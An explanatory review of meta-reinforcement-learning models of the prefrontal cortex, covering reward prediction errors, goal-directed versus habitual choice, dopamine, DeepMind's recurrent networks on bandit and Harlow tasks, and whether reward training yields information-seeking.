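# Meta-reinforcement-learning models of the prefrontal cortex: what the Harlow and two-step tasks show about information-seeking

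## What do "goal-directed", "habitual" and "information-seeking" mean in this research?

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains a neural network by reward on many related tasks until the network's own activity carries out a learning procedure on each new one. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described the method in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). Two years later, members of the same group proposed it as a theory of the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that supports planning and working memory. Their networks, trained without examples of correct behaviour, came to behave much as animals do on two laboratory tasks. In the first, which the psychologist Harry Harlow devised for monkeys, the animal must find out which of two unfamiliar objects hides food. The second, the two-step task, is a common test of planning in people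 and rats.

Some readers take this resemblance as evidence that seeking information can become a purpose of a system without anyone building it in. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) make the narrower claim that the trained network acquires a learning procedure that handles the trade-off between trying things out and using what it already knows. The broader conclusion would matter for artificial intelligence because information helps with almost any goal. A system that books travel and a system that trades shares would both collect more reward if they knew more. If training on reward tends to produce a purpose of gathering information, developers will get that purpose in systems they trained for something else. Whether the two tasks support this conclusion depends on a few terms that have technical meanings in this field.

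### Reward, value and prediction error

Reinforcement learning is learning from rewards rather than from demonstrations of what to do. In the standard formal setting, which Jensen (2023) sets out in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward (which may be zero or negative) and arrives in a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal is to learn a policy that collects as much total reward as possible. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward *t* steps away multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ lies between 0 and 1.

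The value of a state is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from that state onwards while it follows its policy. A rat at a junction in a maze finds no food there, but one junction can still have a higher value than another because of where it leads. Many algorithms estimate values from experience by means of the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward expected before:

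δ = r + γV(next state) − V(present state)

After each step the agent adds αδ to its estimate for the present state, where α, the learning rate, is a small number.

Suppose a rat expects 0.5 from a lever, where a food pellet counts as 1, and α is 0.1. The rat presses and a pellet arrives, which ends the trial. The prediction error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the lever's value rises to 0.55. The next press brings nothing, so the error is −0.55 and the value falls to 0.495. Now suppose a tone with a value of 0.2 sounds before the lever appears. The tone brings no food, but it leads to a lever worth 0.495. Leaving out the discount, the error is 0 + 0.495 − 0.2 = 0.295, and the tone's value rises to about 0.23. Over many trials, value spreads backwards in this way from the food to the earliest reliable sign of it.

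### Choosing with a model and without one

In model-free choice, an agent takes the action with the highest stored value, learned from past reward, without predicting what each action leads to. The rat in the example could press the lever this way without representing pellets at all. In model-based choice, the agent predicts what each action leads to and values those outcomes at the time of choice. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe this as a search through a decision tree. The root is the present state, the branches are possible actions and their likely consequences, and the agent adds up the value of the outcomes along each branch.

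Model-based choice soon outgrows working memory as the decision tree gets deeper, whereas model-free choice looks up a stored value, which takes almost no computation. But a stored value changes only through direct experience. If the food at the end of a maze disappears, a model-free rat has to run the maze and find no food, probably several times, before the values at the earlier junctions fall. A model-based rat that learns of the change can act on it at the next choice.

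Psychologists had evidence that animals keep more than a record of past reward well before anyone wrote these algorithms down. In Edward Tolman's tradition of maze experiments, rats that had explored a maze without reward later learned the way to food faster than rats new to the maze. Dolan and Dayan also describe an experiment in which thirsty rats that were not short of salt learned to press a lever for either water or a sodium solution. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats that had worked for sodium pressed harder than the others, even though the lever now delivered nothing. A record of how well each drink had relieved thirst would not predict this difference. The rats had learned what was in the drink before they needed salt.

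### The devaluation experiment

Experimental psychologists draw a similar contrast between goal-directed and habitual actions. Dolan and Dayan call an action goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of how the action relates to its consequences and the animal desires the outcome at the moment of choice. A goal-directed action therefore changes when either its consequences or their current value changes. A habitual action is one that the situation triggers because of past reinforcement, and it persists even after its outcome loses its value.

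Watching an animal press a lever for food cannot show which of these is going on. The classic test is outcome devaluation, and Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) describe the usual design in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits*. A rat learns to press two levers, the left for pellets of one flavour and the right for another. The experimenters then devalue one flavour by pairing it with illness in a different setting, without the levers. They return the rat to the levers and count its presses while neither lever delivers anything.

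Withholding the food is the most important part of the test, because a rat that kept getting spoiled pellets could learn press by press that the left lever now gives bad food, as a model-free learner would. Without pellets, the illness can affect the left lever in particular only if the rat knows that this lever leads to that flavour. A recently sick rat that gets no food may also press less in general, and comparing the two levers removes that effect.

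After moderate training, rats favour the lever whose food is still good, so their pressing is goal-directed. After long training, under suitable conditions, spoiling the food no longer changes how much they press. According to Dolan and Dayan, habits form most readily when the animal has a single action with a single outcome, on a schedule that makes reward available only at intervals. Tricomi and colleagues found the same shift in people. They trained one group briefly and another extensively before devaluing the outcome, and only the briefly trained group responded to the change. The terms therefore describe how an animal controls a particular action at a particular stage of training, so the same rat's lever pressing can be goal-directed in the first week and habitual some weeks later.

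Many researchers understandably treat habitual behaviour as model-free and goal-directed behaviour as model-based, because the two kinds of algorithm reproduce the two patterns of lever pressing. A model-free learner keeps pressing the left lever because it has a stored value for the lever that the experiment hasn't changed. A model-based learner predicts the pellet, evaluates it at its current value and doesn't press. Akam and colleagues equate the pairs outright, and Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe how the literatures on animals and on machine learning merged until habits were simply attributed to model-free algorithms.

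The fit is imperfect on both sides, though. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024) argues that model-free learning depends entirely on how rewarding past outcomes were, while a habit in the older sense is independent of outcomes. If pressing the lever delivers the spoiled pellets, a model-free learner will revise its stored value and stop fairly soon, while a habit might last much longer.

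The mismatch on the model-based side gets less attention but bears more on the DeepMind results. A model can be partial, as in the model-based agent that Akam and colleagues simulated. That agent has a model of how likely each action is to lead to each of two places, but it stores the value of each place as a number that it adjusts using prediction errors. If someone spoiled the food at one place without letting the agent taste it there, the stored value would not change and the agent would choose as before. It would therefore fail a devaluation test even though it picks its actions in a model-based way.

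"Model-based" and "model-free" describe how an agent computes a choice, while "goal-directed" and "habitual" describe what the choice depends on. The connection between them has to be tested by experiment, as Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) did in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*.

### Three things that go by the name of information-seeking

Any agent that learns from reward gains information as it acts. It presses a lever because it expects food, sees whether food comes and adjusts. The rats that wandered through Tolman's mazes learned the layout in a similar incidental way. Learning this way does not require a preference for informative actions, and the simple rule in the numerical example above can do it.

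A stronger case is choosing a more informative option without giving up expected reward. If two levers have given the same average reward so far, one over fifty presses and the other over two, an agent learns more by pressing the less familiar one. But this choice is hard to interpret, because a liking for novelty would also produce it, and so would chance half the time.

Costly information-seeking means giving up expected reward now to learn something that raises reward later. Suppose lever A gives a pellet on 60% of presses, and lever B, which the agent has never tried, is equally likely to give one on every press or never. With one press left, the agent should choose A, which yields 0.6 pellets on average against 0.5 for B. With six presses left, choosing A every time yields 3.6 pellets on average. Trying B first gives up 0.1 pellets on that press but raises the average total to 4.5. Half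 the time B gives a pellet, and the agent keeps pressing it and collects six. The other half, the agent gets nothing from B, returns to A and collects three on average. The sacrifice makes sense only because the agent can use what it learns in later choices.

The Horizon Task, which Wilson and colleagues developed for people, exploits this. As *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains, participants play short games with two options whose payoffs are unknown to them but fixed within a game, and the experimenters vary how many choices remain. When six choices remain, trying the lesser-known option early can lead to better later choices, but when only one remains, participants cannot use what they learn. The one-choice games therefore show how much a person likes or avoids uncertain options for other reasons, and researchers can compare this with the person's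 choices in the longer games.

People will also pay for information they cannot use. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2016) reports an experiment in which participants could learn a lottery's result early, at a price, but could not act on it. They chose to learn it early on about 44% of trials, less often as the price rose, and gave up 2.87% of the available winnings on average. Embrey, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning*, call such information noninstrumental. Buying it is costly, but it doesn't count as costly information-seeking as defined above, because the information cannot raise later reward.

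Given this distinction, saying that information-seeking "becomes a purpose" could mean that a system will give up reward for useful information, or that it seeks information for its own sake, as the lottery players seem to have done. The optimal player of levers A and B fits only the first meaning. Giving up reward for information also does not show whether the behaviour is goal-directed, since an animal that has always gained by checking first might keep checking out of habit when there is nothing left to learn.

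### Dopamine and the prefrontal cortex

The part of the claim about brains starts from a theory about dopamine, a chemical that midbrain neurons release onto other regions. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague compared recordings from macaques with the prediction error defined above. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), between 55 and 80% of the recorded dopamine neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or at a cue that predicted one. These neurons did not change their firing when a fully expected reward arrived, and they fired less when an expected reward failed to come. On the standard view, this signal drives learning by changing the strength of connections in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, so that rewarded actions become more likely.

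Later experiments tested whether dopamine activity causes learning. An animal that already expects food from one cue normally learns little about a second cue added to it, because the food is not surprising. Steinberg and colleagues used light to stimulate the dopamine neurons of rats in this situation, and the rats did learn about the added cue.

Some evidence conflicts with the theory that dopamine signals prediction errors. Dudhabhate and Costa list dopamine neurons whose activity does not look like a prediction error, and experiments in which dopamine supports learning without reward. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, paired a tone with sugar water for mice, leaving either 60 or 600 seconds between pairings. The 60-second group needed about 94 pairings to learn and the 600-second group about nine,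 so both took about the same total time, and the dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern. Standard models assume that more pairings in a given period produce more learning, but here ten times as many produced no more. Other evidence favours the theory. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, varied how well a cue predicted reward for mice. A commentary on that study, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concludes that the dopamine responses do follow prediction errors once the calculation includes the animal's beliefs about the task. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, call the original form of the theory "probably too simple", which seems fair. This debate does not affect the findings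 on how DeepMind's networks behave, because their training algorithm is known, but it does affect how far the networks can stand in for a brain.

Dolan and Dayan report that in devaluation experiments, rats with damage to the prelimbic area of the prefrontal cortex no longer adjust their behaviour when a food is spoiled, while rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic area still do so even after long training. (Researchers disagree on which region of the primate brain corresponds to the infralimbic area.) Recordings show that prefrontal neurons also represent the expected value of actions and objects, along with recent choices and rewards. Wang and colleagues point out in their 2018 paper that these are the components of a complete reinforcement-learning procedure that operates in the neurons' activity, whereas dopamine works by changing the connections between neurons.

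The brain then appears to have two systems for learning from reward, and it is unclear why. One explanation is that dopamine drives model-free learning and the prefrontal cortex handles model-based learning. Wang and colleagues doubt this division because dopamine signals also reflect the structure of a task. In an experiment with monkeys, for example, when two targets swap roles, the dopamine response to one target changes as soon as the monkey has seen the change in the other. They propose instead that dopamine trains the prefrontal network over a long series of related tasks, until the network's activity can do the learning within each new task.

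## How can reward training produce a network that learns with its weights frozen?

A neural network can store what it has learned both in its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its units, and in its activity, which is the pattern of signals running through those connections. The weights change slowly and usually only during training, while the activity changes with every input. In meta-RL, the slow training of the weights is called the outer loop, and the fast learning in the activity within a single episode is called the inner loop. An episode is one task instance, such as one pair of slot-machine arms, and a trial is one round of choice and outcome within it.

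In 2001 Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a series of related problems, and at each step gave it the correct answer to the previous step as an extra input. After training, the network could improve on new problems with its weights frozen. In 2016 Wang and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the correct answers with rewards. Duan, Schulman and colleagues reported nearly the same method in *RL²* at about the same time.

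### Training on a family of tasks

The simplest task in the 2016 experiments is the two-armed bandit. Each arm gives a reward with its own probability, which the player doesn't know. At the start of every 100-trial episode, a program drew both probabilities at random between 0 and 1 and kept them fixed until the episode ended. Over thousands of episodes neither arm is better on average, so storing a preference for one arm in the weights gains nothing. To beat chance, the network has to base its choices on what has happened since the episode began, so the outer loop strengthens weights that make it use that history well.

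Learning with frozen weights requires a memory. Wang and colleagues used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network whose units feed their signals back into the network at the next step. Each LSTM unit copies a stored number from one step to the next unless its gates change it. An input gate controls how much new information enters, a forget gate how much of the old number stays, and an output gate how much the unit passes on. The bandit network had 48 of these units. On each trial it received its last action, the reward that followed and the trial number. In tasks with something to see, the network also received the current observation. It produced a probability for each action and an estimate of the reward still to come, and the program picked an action at random according to the probabilities.

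The program reset the network's activity at the start of each episode, so only the weights carried information from one pair of arms to the next, and no single episode changed them much. After training, the researchers froze the weights and ran the network on new tasks from the same distribution or a slightly altered one. Any improvement within a test episode therefore had to come from changes in the network's activity.

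### The objective

The outer loop was an algorithm called advantage actor-critic. The "actor" is the set of action probabilities and the "critic" is the value estimate. At each step *t* the algorithm adjusts the weights to increase

log π(a_t) · δ_t − ½ β_v δ_t² + β_e H(π_t)

where

δ_t = R_t − V_t

R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here π(a_t) is the probability the network gave to the action it took, V_t is its value estimate, and R_t is the discounted reward that followed. If the recorded sequence stops before the episode ends, the algorithm substitutes the network's value estimate for the missing rewards. The constants β_v and β_e weight the second and third terms. The quantity δ is a reward prediction error like the one in the lever example earlier, except that it can be based on a long run of rewards instead of a single step.

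The term log π(a_t) · δ_t trains the policy. Suppose the network estimated 5 units of reward from some point onwards and then collected 5.6. δ is then 0.6, so the algorithm changes the weights to make the network slightly more likely to take the same action after the same history. If it had collected 4, the action would become less likely. Subtracting the value estimate makes these changes less noisy and learning more stable without altering their average direction, as Jensen explains.

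The term −½ β_v δ_t² trains the value estimate, because the objective rises as the estimate gets closer to the reward that followed.

H is the entropy of the action probabilities, which measures how evenly the network spreads its choices. With two actions, it is about 0.69 when the probabilities are equal and 0.06 when they are 99% and 1%. According to *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which introduced the version of the algorithm that the DeepMind group used, adding entropy to the objective improves exploration by keeping a network from settling too early on a poor fixed choice. The outer loop can strengthen only actions that the network sometimes takes, so a network that stopped pulling an arm in its first hundred episodes would never learn when to pull it.

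"Trained on reward alone" is therefore slightly inaccurate, because the objective also includes a term that favours varied choices. Wang and colleagues reduced the term's weight, β_e, from 1 to 0 over the course of bandit training, and held it at 0.05 for the two-step task and 0.001 for their version of Harlow's task. The term favours randomness but gives no special credit for information, so an arm that the network has pulled fifty times counts the same as one it has never pulled. At test the term has no direct effect, because the weights no longer change.

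All three terms act on the recurrent connections as well as the outputs. Backpropagation through time, which computes the weight changes, traces each weight's effect back through the sequence of steps, which in the bandit task covered all 100 trials. If a reward on trial 30 depended on something the network stored on trial 1, the weights that controlled the storing get part of the credit. Training on rewards can therefore build a memory for whichever past events help predict later ones.

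### Results on the two-armed bandit

After 20,000 training episodes, Wang and colleagues froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new pairs of arms. They measured its cumulative regret, the total expected reward it lost by pulling the worse arm. If the arms give a reward 70% and 40% of the time, each pull of the worse one adds 0.3 to the regret.

They compared the network with three hand-designed methods. Gittins indices score each arm by combining its record so far with the value of learning more about it. No method does better on average when the true distribution of arms is known and later rewards count for less. UCB (upper confidence bound) scores each arm by its average payout plus a bonus that shrinks as the arm is pulled more. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout rate for each arm, given the evidence so far, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The network lost less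 reward than UCB and Thompson sampling but more than Gittins indices.

That result is strong, but the published curve averages the best five of 100 randomly chosen training settings. The researchers picked the five on one half of the test episodes and scored them on the other half, which is fair. Still, the curve shows what the method can achieve and is only weak evidence of how a typical run performs. The comparison also favors the network, which trained on episodes of exactly this length, while UCB and Thompson sampling have guarantees for long runs of play.

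Duan and colleagues found a similar pattern with more arms. With 5 arms and 100 pulls, their network collected 78.7 units of reward on average, against 78.3 for Gittins indices and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it collected 438.9, against 463.7 for Gittins indices. When they trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method's choices, it matched that method's score. The network could evidently represent a better procedure than the one reward training had found.

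When Wang and colleagues removed only the previous trial's reward from the network's inputs, performance dropped to chance. The outer loop still had the rewards during training, but the network no longer had any evidence about which arm was yielding reward in the current episode. In this method, then, the outer loop uses reward as a score for changing the weights, while the inner loop uses it as information to learn from.

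Jensen repeated the bandit experiment and plotted the network's activity. In every episode the activity started from the same point, then moved to a region that depended on the arms' payout rates. When the two rates were close, the network took longer to settle on an arm.

### An arm that costs reward and gives information

The two-armed bandit does not clearly show whether a network will give up reward for information, because the less familiar arm may also look like the better bet. Another of the 2016 experiments avoids this problem with an eleven-armed bandit. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh never pays more than 1, but its payout identifies the best arm. For example, a payout of 0.2 means that arm 2 is best. On average, choosing one of the first ten arms at random yields 1.4, while the eleventh yields 0.55. Each episode lasts five trials.

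The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first and the best arm on the remaining four trials. This is costly information-seeking in the sense defined earlier, since the network gave up 0.85 units of expected reward on the first trial to get information that it then used. This strategy earns 20.55 units on average over the five trials, whereas trying the ordinary arms in turn until finding the one that pays 5 would earn 11.

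The objective has no term for information. The network learns to seek information because R_t for the first pull includes the rewards from later pulls. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes the need to explore as implicit in the goal of collecting reward over a longer stretch. Wang and colleagues set γ to 0.8 in this experiment, so the discounted total is about 12.4 for starting with the informative arm and 6.8 for searching blindly. If γ were 0.1, the totals would be about 1.1 and 1.6, and the same training would favour blind search. Giving up immediate reward for information therefore depends on the researchers' choice of γ, as well as on a task in which the information was worth having.

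### Why the inner loop can differ from the outer loop

The outer loop makes small adjustments to thousands of weights. The procedure that runs in the network's activity need not work the same way, and two experiments show that it doesn't.

In one bandit task, the payout probabilities of the two arms always added up to 1, so a failure on the left arm was also evidence for the right one. Standard UCB and Thompson sampling do not use this link. Networks trained on linked arms did use it, and performed about as well as Gittins indices. The same networks did worse than others on arms with independent probabilities, because their learning procedure relied on the link even where it did not hold.

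The other experiment concerns the speed of learning. Behrens and colleagues had people choose between two options whose chances of reward were steady in one part of the session and kept reversing in another. People gave recent outcomes more weight when the chances kept reversing, as they should, because old outcomes soon became irrelevant. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) trained a network for 40,000 episodes in which this volatility varied, froze the weights and gave the network a similar test. For 100 trials one option gave a reward with a constant probability of 0.25 or 0.75, and for another 100 its probability switched between 0.2 and 0.8 every 25 trials.

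To estimate how fast the network was learning, the researchers fitted the rule from the lever example (new estimate = old estimate + αδ) to its choices, ten trials at a time. The fitted α was higher in the volatile stretches, as it had been for people. About 37% of the network's units tracked the volatility. The fitted inner learning rates were orders of magnitude larger than the outer loop's rate of 0.00005.

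The outer rate and the fitted inner rate aren't strictly comparable, because the outer rate scales changes to weights and the inner rate scales changes to an estimate of an option's payout. Still, at a rate of 0.00005 per trial, an estimate would take almost 14,000 trials to get halfway to the right value, and these test episodes had 200. The inner rate also changed with the volatility, while the outer rate was constant during training and zero at test, which is better evidence that the two procedures differ.

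The fitted learning rate is also only a summary of the network's behaviour. In a similar 2016 experiment, the network lost less reward than a learner using the αδ rule with the best fixed rate, 0.5. A model of the network's choices fitted better when it allowed for occasional lapses, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the network was not following the αδ rule exactly.

### The theory of the prefrontal cortex

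The 2018 paper proposes that the brain meets the same conditions as these networks, based on three premises. First, the prefrontal cortex and the connected parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus form a recurrent network that receives information about recent actions and rewards and produces actions and value estimates. Second, dopamine carries a reward prediction error that adjusts the connections in this network by model-free learning. Third, the animal faces a series of related tasks. Wang and colleagues took these premises from earlier research and added the claim that together they are sufficient to produce a second, faster learning procedure in the network's activity.

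The simulations bear this out for artificial networks. They are weaker evidence about brains, because the model treats almost the whole prefrontal cortex as one uniform network, and the researchers aimed to reproduce the broad pattern of each result without fitting the data closely. (Experiments on animals have since tested the theory more directly.)

The theory explains why the monkeys' dopamine response reflected the swap in targets. It proposes that the value estimate in the prediction error comes from the prefrontal network, whose activity reflects the swap at once, even though dopamine trains that network in a model-free way. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on this task, it produced prediction errors with the same pattern.

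Dopamine has two roles in the theory, which correspond to the two functions of reward in the bandit network. Over many tasks, it changes the strength of connections, as in the standard account. Within a task, because its release depends on reward, it can also carry information to the prefrontal network about what has just happened. To test whether a prediction error could serve this second role, the researchers built a version of the network that received the error as an input instead of the reward. It behaved comparably on the other tasks in the paper.

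They then used this version to reinterpret an experiment by Stopper and colleagues, in which rats chose between a lever that always gave a small reward and one that sometimes gave a large reward. When the experimenters suppressed dopamine activity just as one lever delivered its reward, the rats came to choose that lever less. When they triggered dopamine after the risky lever gave nothing, the rats chose it more. The usual interpretation is that the artificial signals strengthened or weakened connections. In the simulation, the safe option gave a reward of 1 and the risky one gave either 4 or nothing. To imitate the suppression, the modelers subtracted 4 from the network's prediction-error input when the risky option gave a reward. To imitate the stimulation, they added 1 when it gave nothing. The network's preferences shifted much as the rats' had, with every weight frozen. Such a shift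 therefore does not require a change in connections, although it is impossible to tell from the rats' choices whether connections in their brains changed.

### The activity as a belief about the task

The network's activity, described so far as a learning procedure, can also be described as keeping track of which task the network is in. Each episode contains a latent state, a hidden fact such as which arm pays more, that the network must infer from outcomes. The best any agent can do is hold a belief, a probability for each possible value of the hidden fact, and update it with Bayes' rule after each outcome. Suppose one arm pays 75% of the time and the other 25%, and each is equally likely to be the better one. If the left arm pays on the first pull, the probability that it is the better one rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If it pays again, the probability rises to 0.9.

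Duan and colleagues noted in 2016 that an agent in their setting has to act on its belief about which task it faces. Ortega, Wang and colleagues developed this idea theoretically in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), arguing that training on a distribution of tasks leads the network's memory to track the summary of past outcomes that a Bayesian agent would need. For two independent arms, that summary is four numbers, the counts of payouts and failures on each arm.

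Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, tested whether a meta-RL network's activity carries a belief about the task. They trained an ordinary meta-RL network on a bandit with ten trials per episode, in which one arm always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0. They also trained a second network whose activity they reset after every trial, so that it could not carry anything forward, and from the second trial on they gave it the identity of the rewarded arm as an input. If the ordinary network's activity carries a belief about the task, the two should behave alike. Both had similar learning curves and the same final behaviour, a random first pull followed by nine correct ones, for an average total reward of 9.5 per episode. They also behaved alike in a corridor with a goal at one end or the other, searching for the goal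 on the first run and going straight to it on the second.

Alver and Precup take this as confirmation that the activity acts as a belief state. The test shows that the information the ordinary network carried forward was as useful as knowing the task's identity. It shows less about the form of that information, because a single outcome is enough to identify the task in these experiments. In the bandit, a rule that repeats the last choice if it was rewarded and switches if it wasn't would also average 9.5, without a belief that builds up over trials.

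In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained networks on four bandit tasks and ten prediction tasks in which evidence accumulates gradually and the ideal behaviour can be calculated exactly. The trained networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the ideal agents. The researchers then tried to map the network's activity onto the ideal agent's belief, and tested whether each could simulate the other. The ideal agent simulated the network's computations well, but the network could not always simulate the ideal agent's. They suggest this is probably because the network keeps details that a belief would discard. For a coin of unknown bias, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads are the same evidence, but the network may store them differently, since nothing in training pushes it to merge them.

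*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) compared networks trained on reward with networks whose memory is trained to predict the next observation and reward. Both kinds came close to the ideal score on the two-armed bandit, but the predictive networks' activity matched the Bayes-optimal beliefs better.

The reward-trained and predictive networks behaved differently on a version of the eleven-armed task. In 2016, Wang and colleagues had made learning easier by encoding the last payout with a separate input for each possible value. Without that encoding, the reward-trained network still learned to give up some immediate reward by pulling the informative arm at the start, but unlike the predictive network, it did not consistently use what it found out.

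The two descriptions hardly conflict on familiar tasks, since updating a belief from outcomes and acting on it is one way of learning, but they suggest different expectations about unfamiliar ones. A network that had acquired a general learning procedure might cope with a new kind of problem, whereas a belief over a fixed family of tasks cannot represent a task outside that family. Alver and Precup use this limit to explain a result from Houthooft and colleagues, in which a simulated ant robot trained to move forward could not go in the opposite direction. They also expect such networks to do poorly when rewards are rare, as they had already observed, because the network then has little evidence about which task it faces.

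## Does Harlow's task show monkeys or networks seeking information?

Harry Harlow complained in 1949 that learning theorists had mostly studied isolated habits and neglected what an animal brings to a new problem from earlier ones. In his own experiment at the University of Wisconsin, he gave the same monkeys hundreds of similar problems in a row. In each problem, a monkey faced two unfamiliar objects, one covering a piece of food and the other an empty well. The monkey moved one object aside and took any food it found. The experimenter then hid the objects, shuffled them between left and right, and let the monkey choose again. The food stayed with the same object, whichever side that object was on, until two new objects replaced the pair for the next problem.

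*Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reviews this experiment and the many that followed it. Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked through 344 problems. On the first eight problems, they chose the right object on the second trial 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, and improved gradually on later trials. On the last 112 problems, they were right on the second trial more than 90% of the time, so almost all the learning took place between the first choice and the second. Harlow called this ability a learning set. Both DeepMind papers describe the experienced monkeys as perfect after a single trial, which is a slight exaggeration.

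According to *Learning to Learn* (Thomas, 2019), psychologists had known since the 1890s that practice on one task can help with another, and in 1942 the anthropologist Gregory Bateson drew hypothetical learning curves much like the ones Harlow later measured. Harlow contributed a good method. His apparatus kept the experimenter from giving the monkey accidental hints, and accuracy on the second trial became the standard measure of a learning set. Most later studies gave each pair of objects six trials.

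### What did the monkeys learn?

Psychologists disagreed about how much a monkey has to understand to do this. Harlow thought the correct response was available from the beginning but competed with other tendencies, which training gradually removed. He identified four of these tendencies from the monkeys' errors. Monkeys kept returning to an object that had no food under it. They went back to the side where they had found food, even though the object had moved. Some preferred the left or right well regardless of which object covered it, though this caused few errors. And after finding food under one object, monkeys sometimes tried the other.

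In a model by Harlow's student Marvin Levine, a monkey has several hypotheses about how to choose, including the correct one, and reward strengthens or weakens these hypotheses instead of single choices. The correct hypothesis is "win-stay, lose-shift", which means choosing an object again if it gave food and switching to the other if it didn't. From the second trial on, a monkey that follows this rule finds food every time, while one that always picks the left well finds it half the time, so the rule gradually replaces the others. Levine could estimate how often monkeys used each hypothesis from their patterns of right and wrong choices. Apart from the correct rule and a random remainder, monkeys measurably used only preferences for a side or an object.

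An older kind of theory, which Reese adapted to learning sets, held that food directly strengthens the choice that came before it, rather than a rule. Several experiments make that hard to believe. In two-trial problems, researchers taught some monkeys to switch objects after finding food, and others to stay with an object that had given nothing. Monkeys learned these rules far more easily than the ordinary rule of staying after a win, which they never learned in a few experiments. Medin found no clear explanation for this, but suggested that an attraction to new objects might be involved.

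Riopelle and colleagues replaced the food on the first trial with a marble, which signalled either that the chosen object would have food on later trials or that it would not. Monkeys learned from the marble about as well as from food. So the first reward in a problem can serve purely as a signal of where later food will be. The trained networks use reward in the same way within an episode.

Monkeys remember specific pairs of objects well, contrary to what Restle's mathematical model implies. The model assumes that monkeys come to rely on abstract cues that hold in every problem and learn to ignore the features of particular objects, so experienced monkeys should remember little about any one pair. Harlow also doubted that his monkeys would do much better than chance if an old pair came back. But in some experiments monkeys retained the right answer almost perfectly for a day after as few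 as six trials, and four monkeys trained extensively on 72 pairs still chose correctly about 90% of the time after one to seven months.

Medin proposed a theory that doesn't rely on abstract rules. In this theory, the monkey predicts how much reward will follow from choosing each object or side, and makes the choice with the highest prediction. After many problems, it expects reward from any new object because the object resembles earlier ones that had food, and the two sides no longer compete with the objects. A single outcome is then enough to decide between the two objects, so these learned expectations alone make the monkey a fast learner. In a computer simulation, the model reproduced the learning curves and a pattern of errors much like the monkeys'.

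All these theories predict that the animal will choose correctly on the second trial, so second-trial accuracy cannot distinguish between them. They explain the learning set entirely by a change in how the monkey uses the outcome of its first choice, and none of them includes a desire for information.

Other experiments show how limited that use could be. Lockhart, Parks and Davenport replaced one of the two objects after the first trial. The monkeys were right on 85% of second trials when the object they had not chosen was replaced, but performed at chance when the chosen one was replaced, whether or not they had found food. An animal that had worked out that exactly one object in each pair covers food could have told from the first outcome whether the remaining object was the right one. With long practice, monkeys in another experiment did learn to use the object they had not chosen, although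 they may only have learned to pick whichever object looked familiar.

Rats provide an even clearer case of using the first outcome without understanding the problem. Early comparisons ranked them far below monkeys, at 60% correct on the second trial after 1,800 problems, against 85% for a rhesus monkey after 400. But those problems used visual objects, and rats rely less on sight. Bailey and Thomas used scented ping-pong balls instead. Each problem had three balls, two with the same smell and one with a different smell, and the odd one was always correct. Thomas reports that three rats averaged 87% correct on the second trial of problems 16 to 30. If they had learned to choose the odd ball, they could have been right on the first trial too, but their first-trial choices stayed at chance.

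One of Harlow's four kinds of error does look like information-seeking. After finding food under one object, monkeys often tried the other, which lost them food. Harlow attributed this to a tendency to explore. Late in training, monkeys were also more often right after an empty well than after a successful first choice. This fits a lingering urge to try the alternative, although Levine estimated that such an urge had no measurable effect. A monkey new to the task may learn something from exploring. Once it knows that an object with food keeps having food, it can learn nothing from the other object that would raise its later reward. At that point the exploring resembles the behaviour of the people who paid to learn a lottery result early, or it may reflect a liking for novelty, which experienced monkeys do show. In Harlow's theory, it is one of the errors a monkey has to drop to master the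 task.

### The networks on Harlow's task

In both papers, the DeepMind group adapted the task for networks. The network received an 84-by-84-pixel image of a simulated screen and could turn its view left or right or do nothing. Each trial began with a small cross, and the network earned a reward of 0.2 by keeping the cross in the centre of its view for four time steps. Two photographs then appeared, one on each side, and the network chose one by turning until it was centred. Throughout an episode, one photograph gave a reward of 1 and the other −1, whichever side they were on. The training photographs came from a set of 1,000. For the test, the researchers froze the weights and used 1,000 new photographs, so the network could not have stored their values in its weights.

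The 2016 version had ten trials per episode. Wang and colleagues compared a network containing a single LSTM, the kind of recurrent network they used in the bandit experiments, with one that stacked two LSTMs. They trained each kind many times with the best training settings, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. The best possible performance was reached by 43% of the stacked networks and 26% of the single ones. A successful network chose the rewarded photograph on every trial after the first, regardless of its first choice.

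Wang and colleagues shortened the episodes to six trials for the 2018 version, to match the usual form of Harlow's task. They trained 50 networks, and 14 reached top performance after about 100,000 episodes on each of 32 parallel threads. The published learning curves, which closely resemble the monkeys', are averages over these 14.

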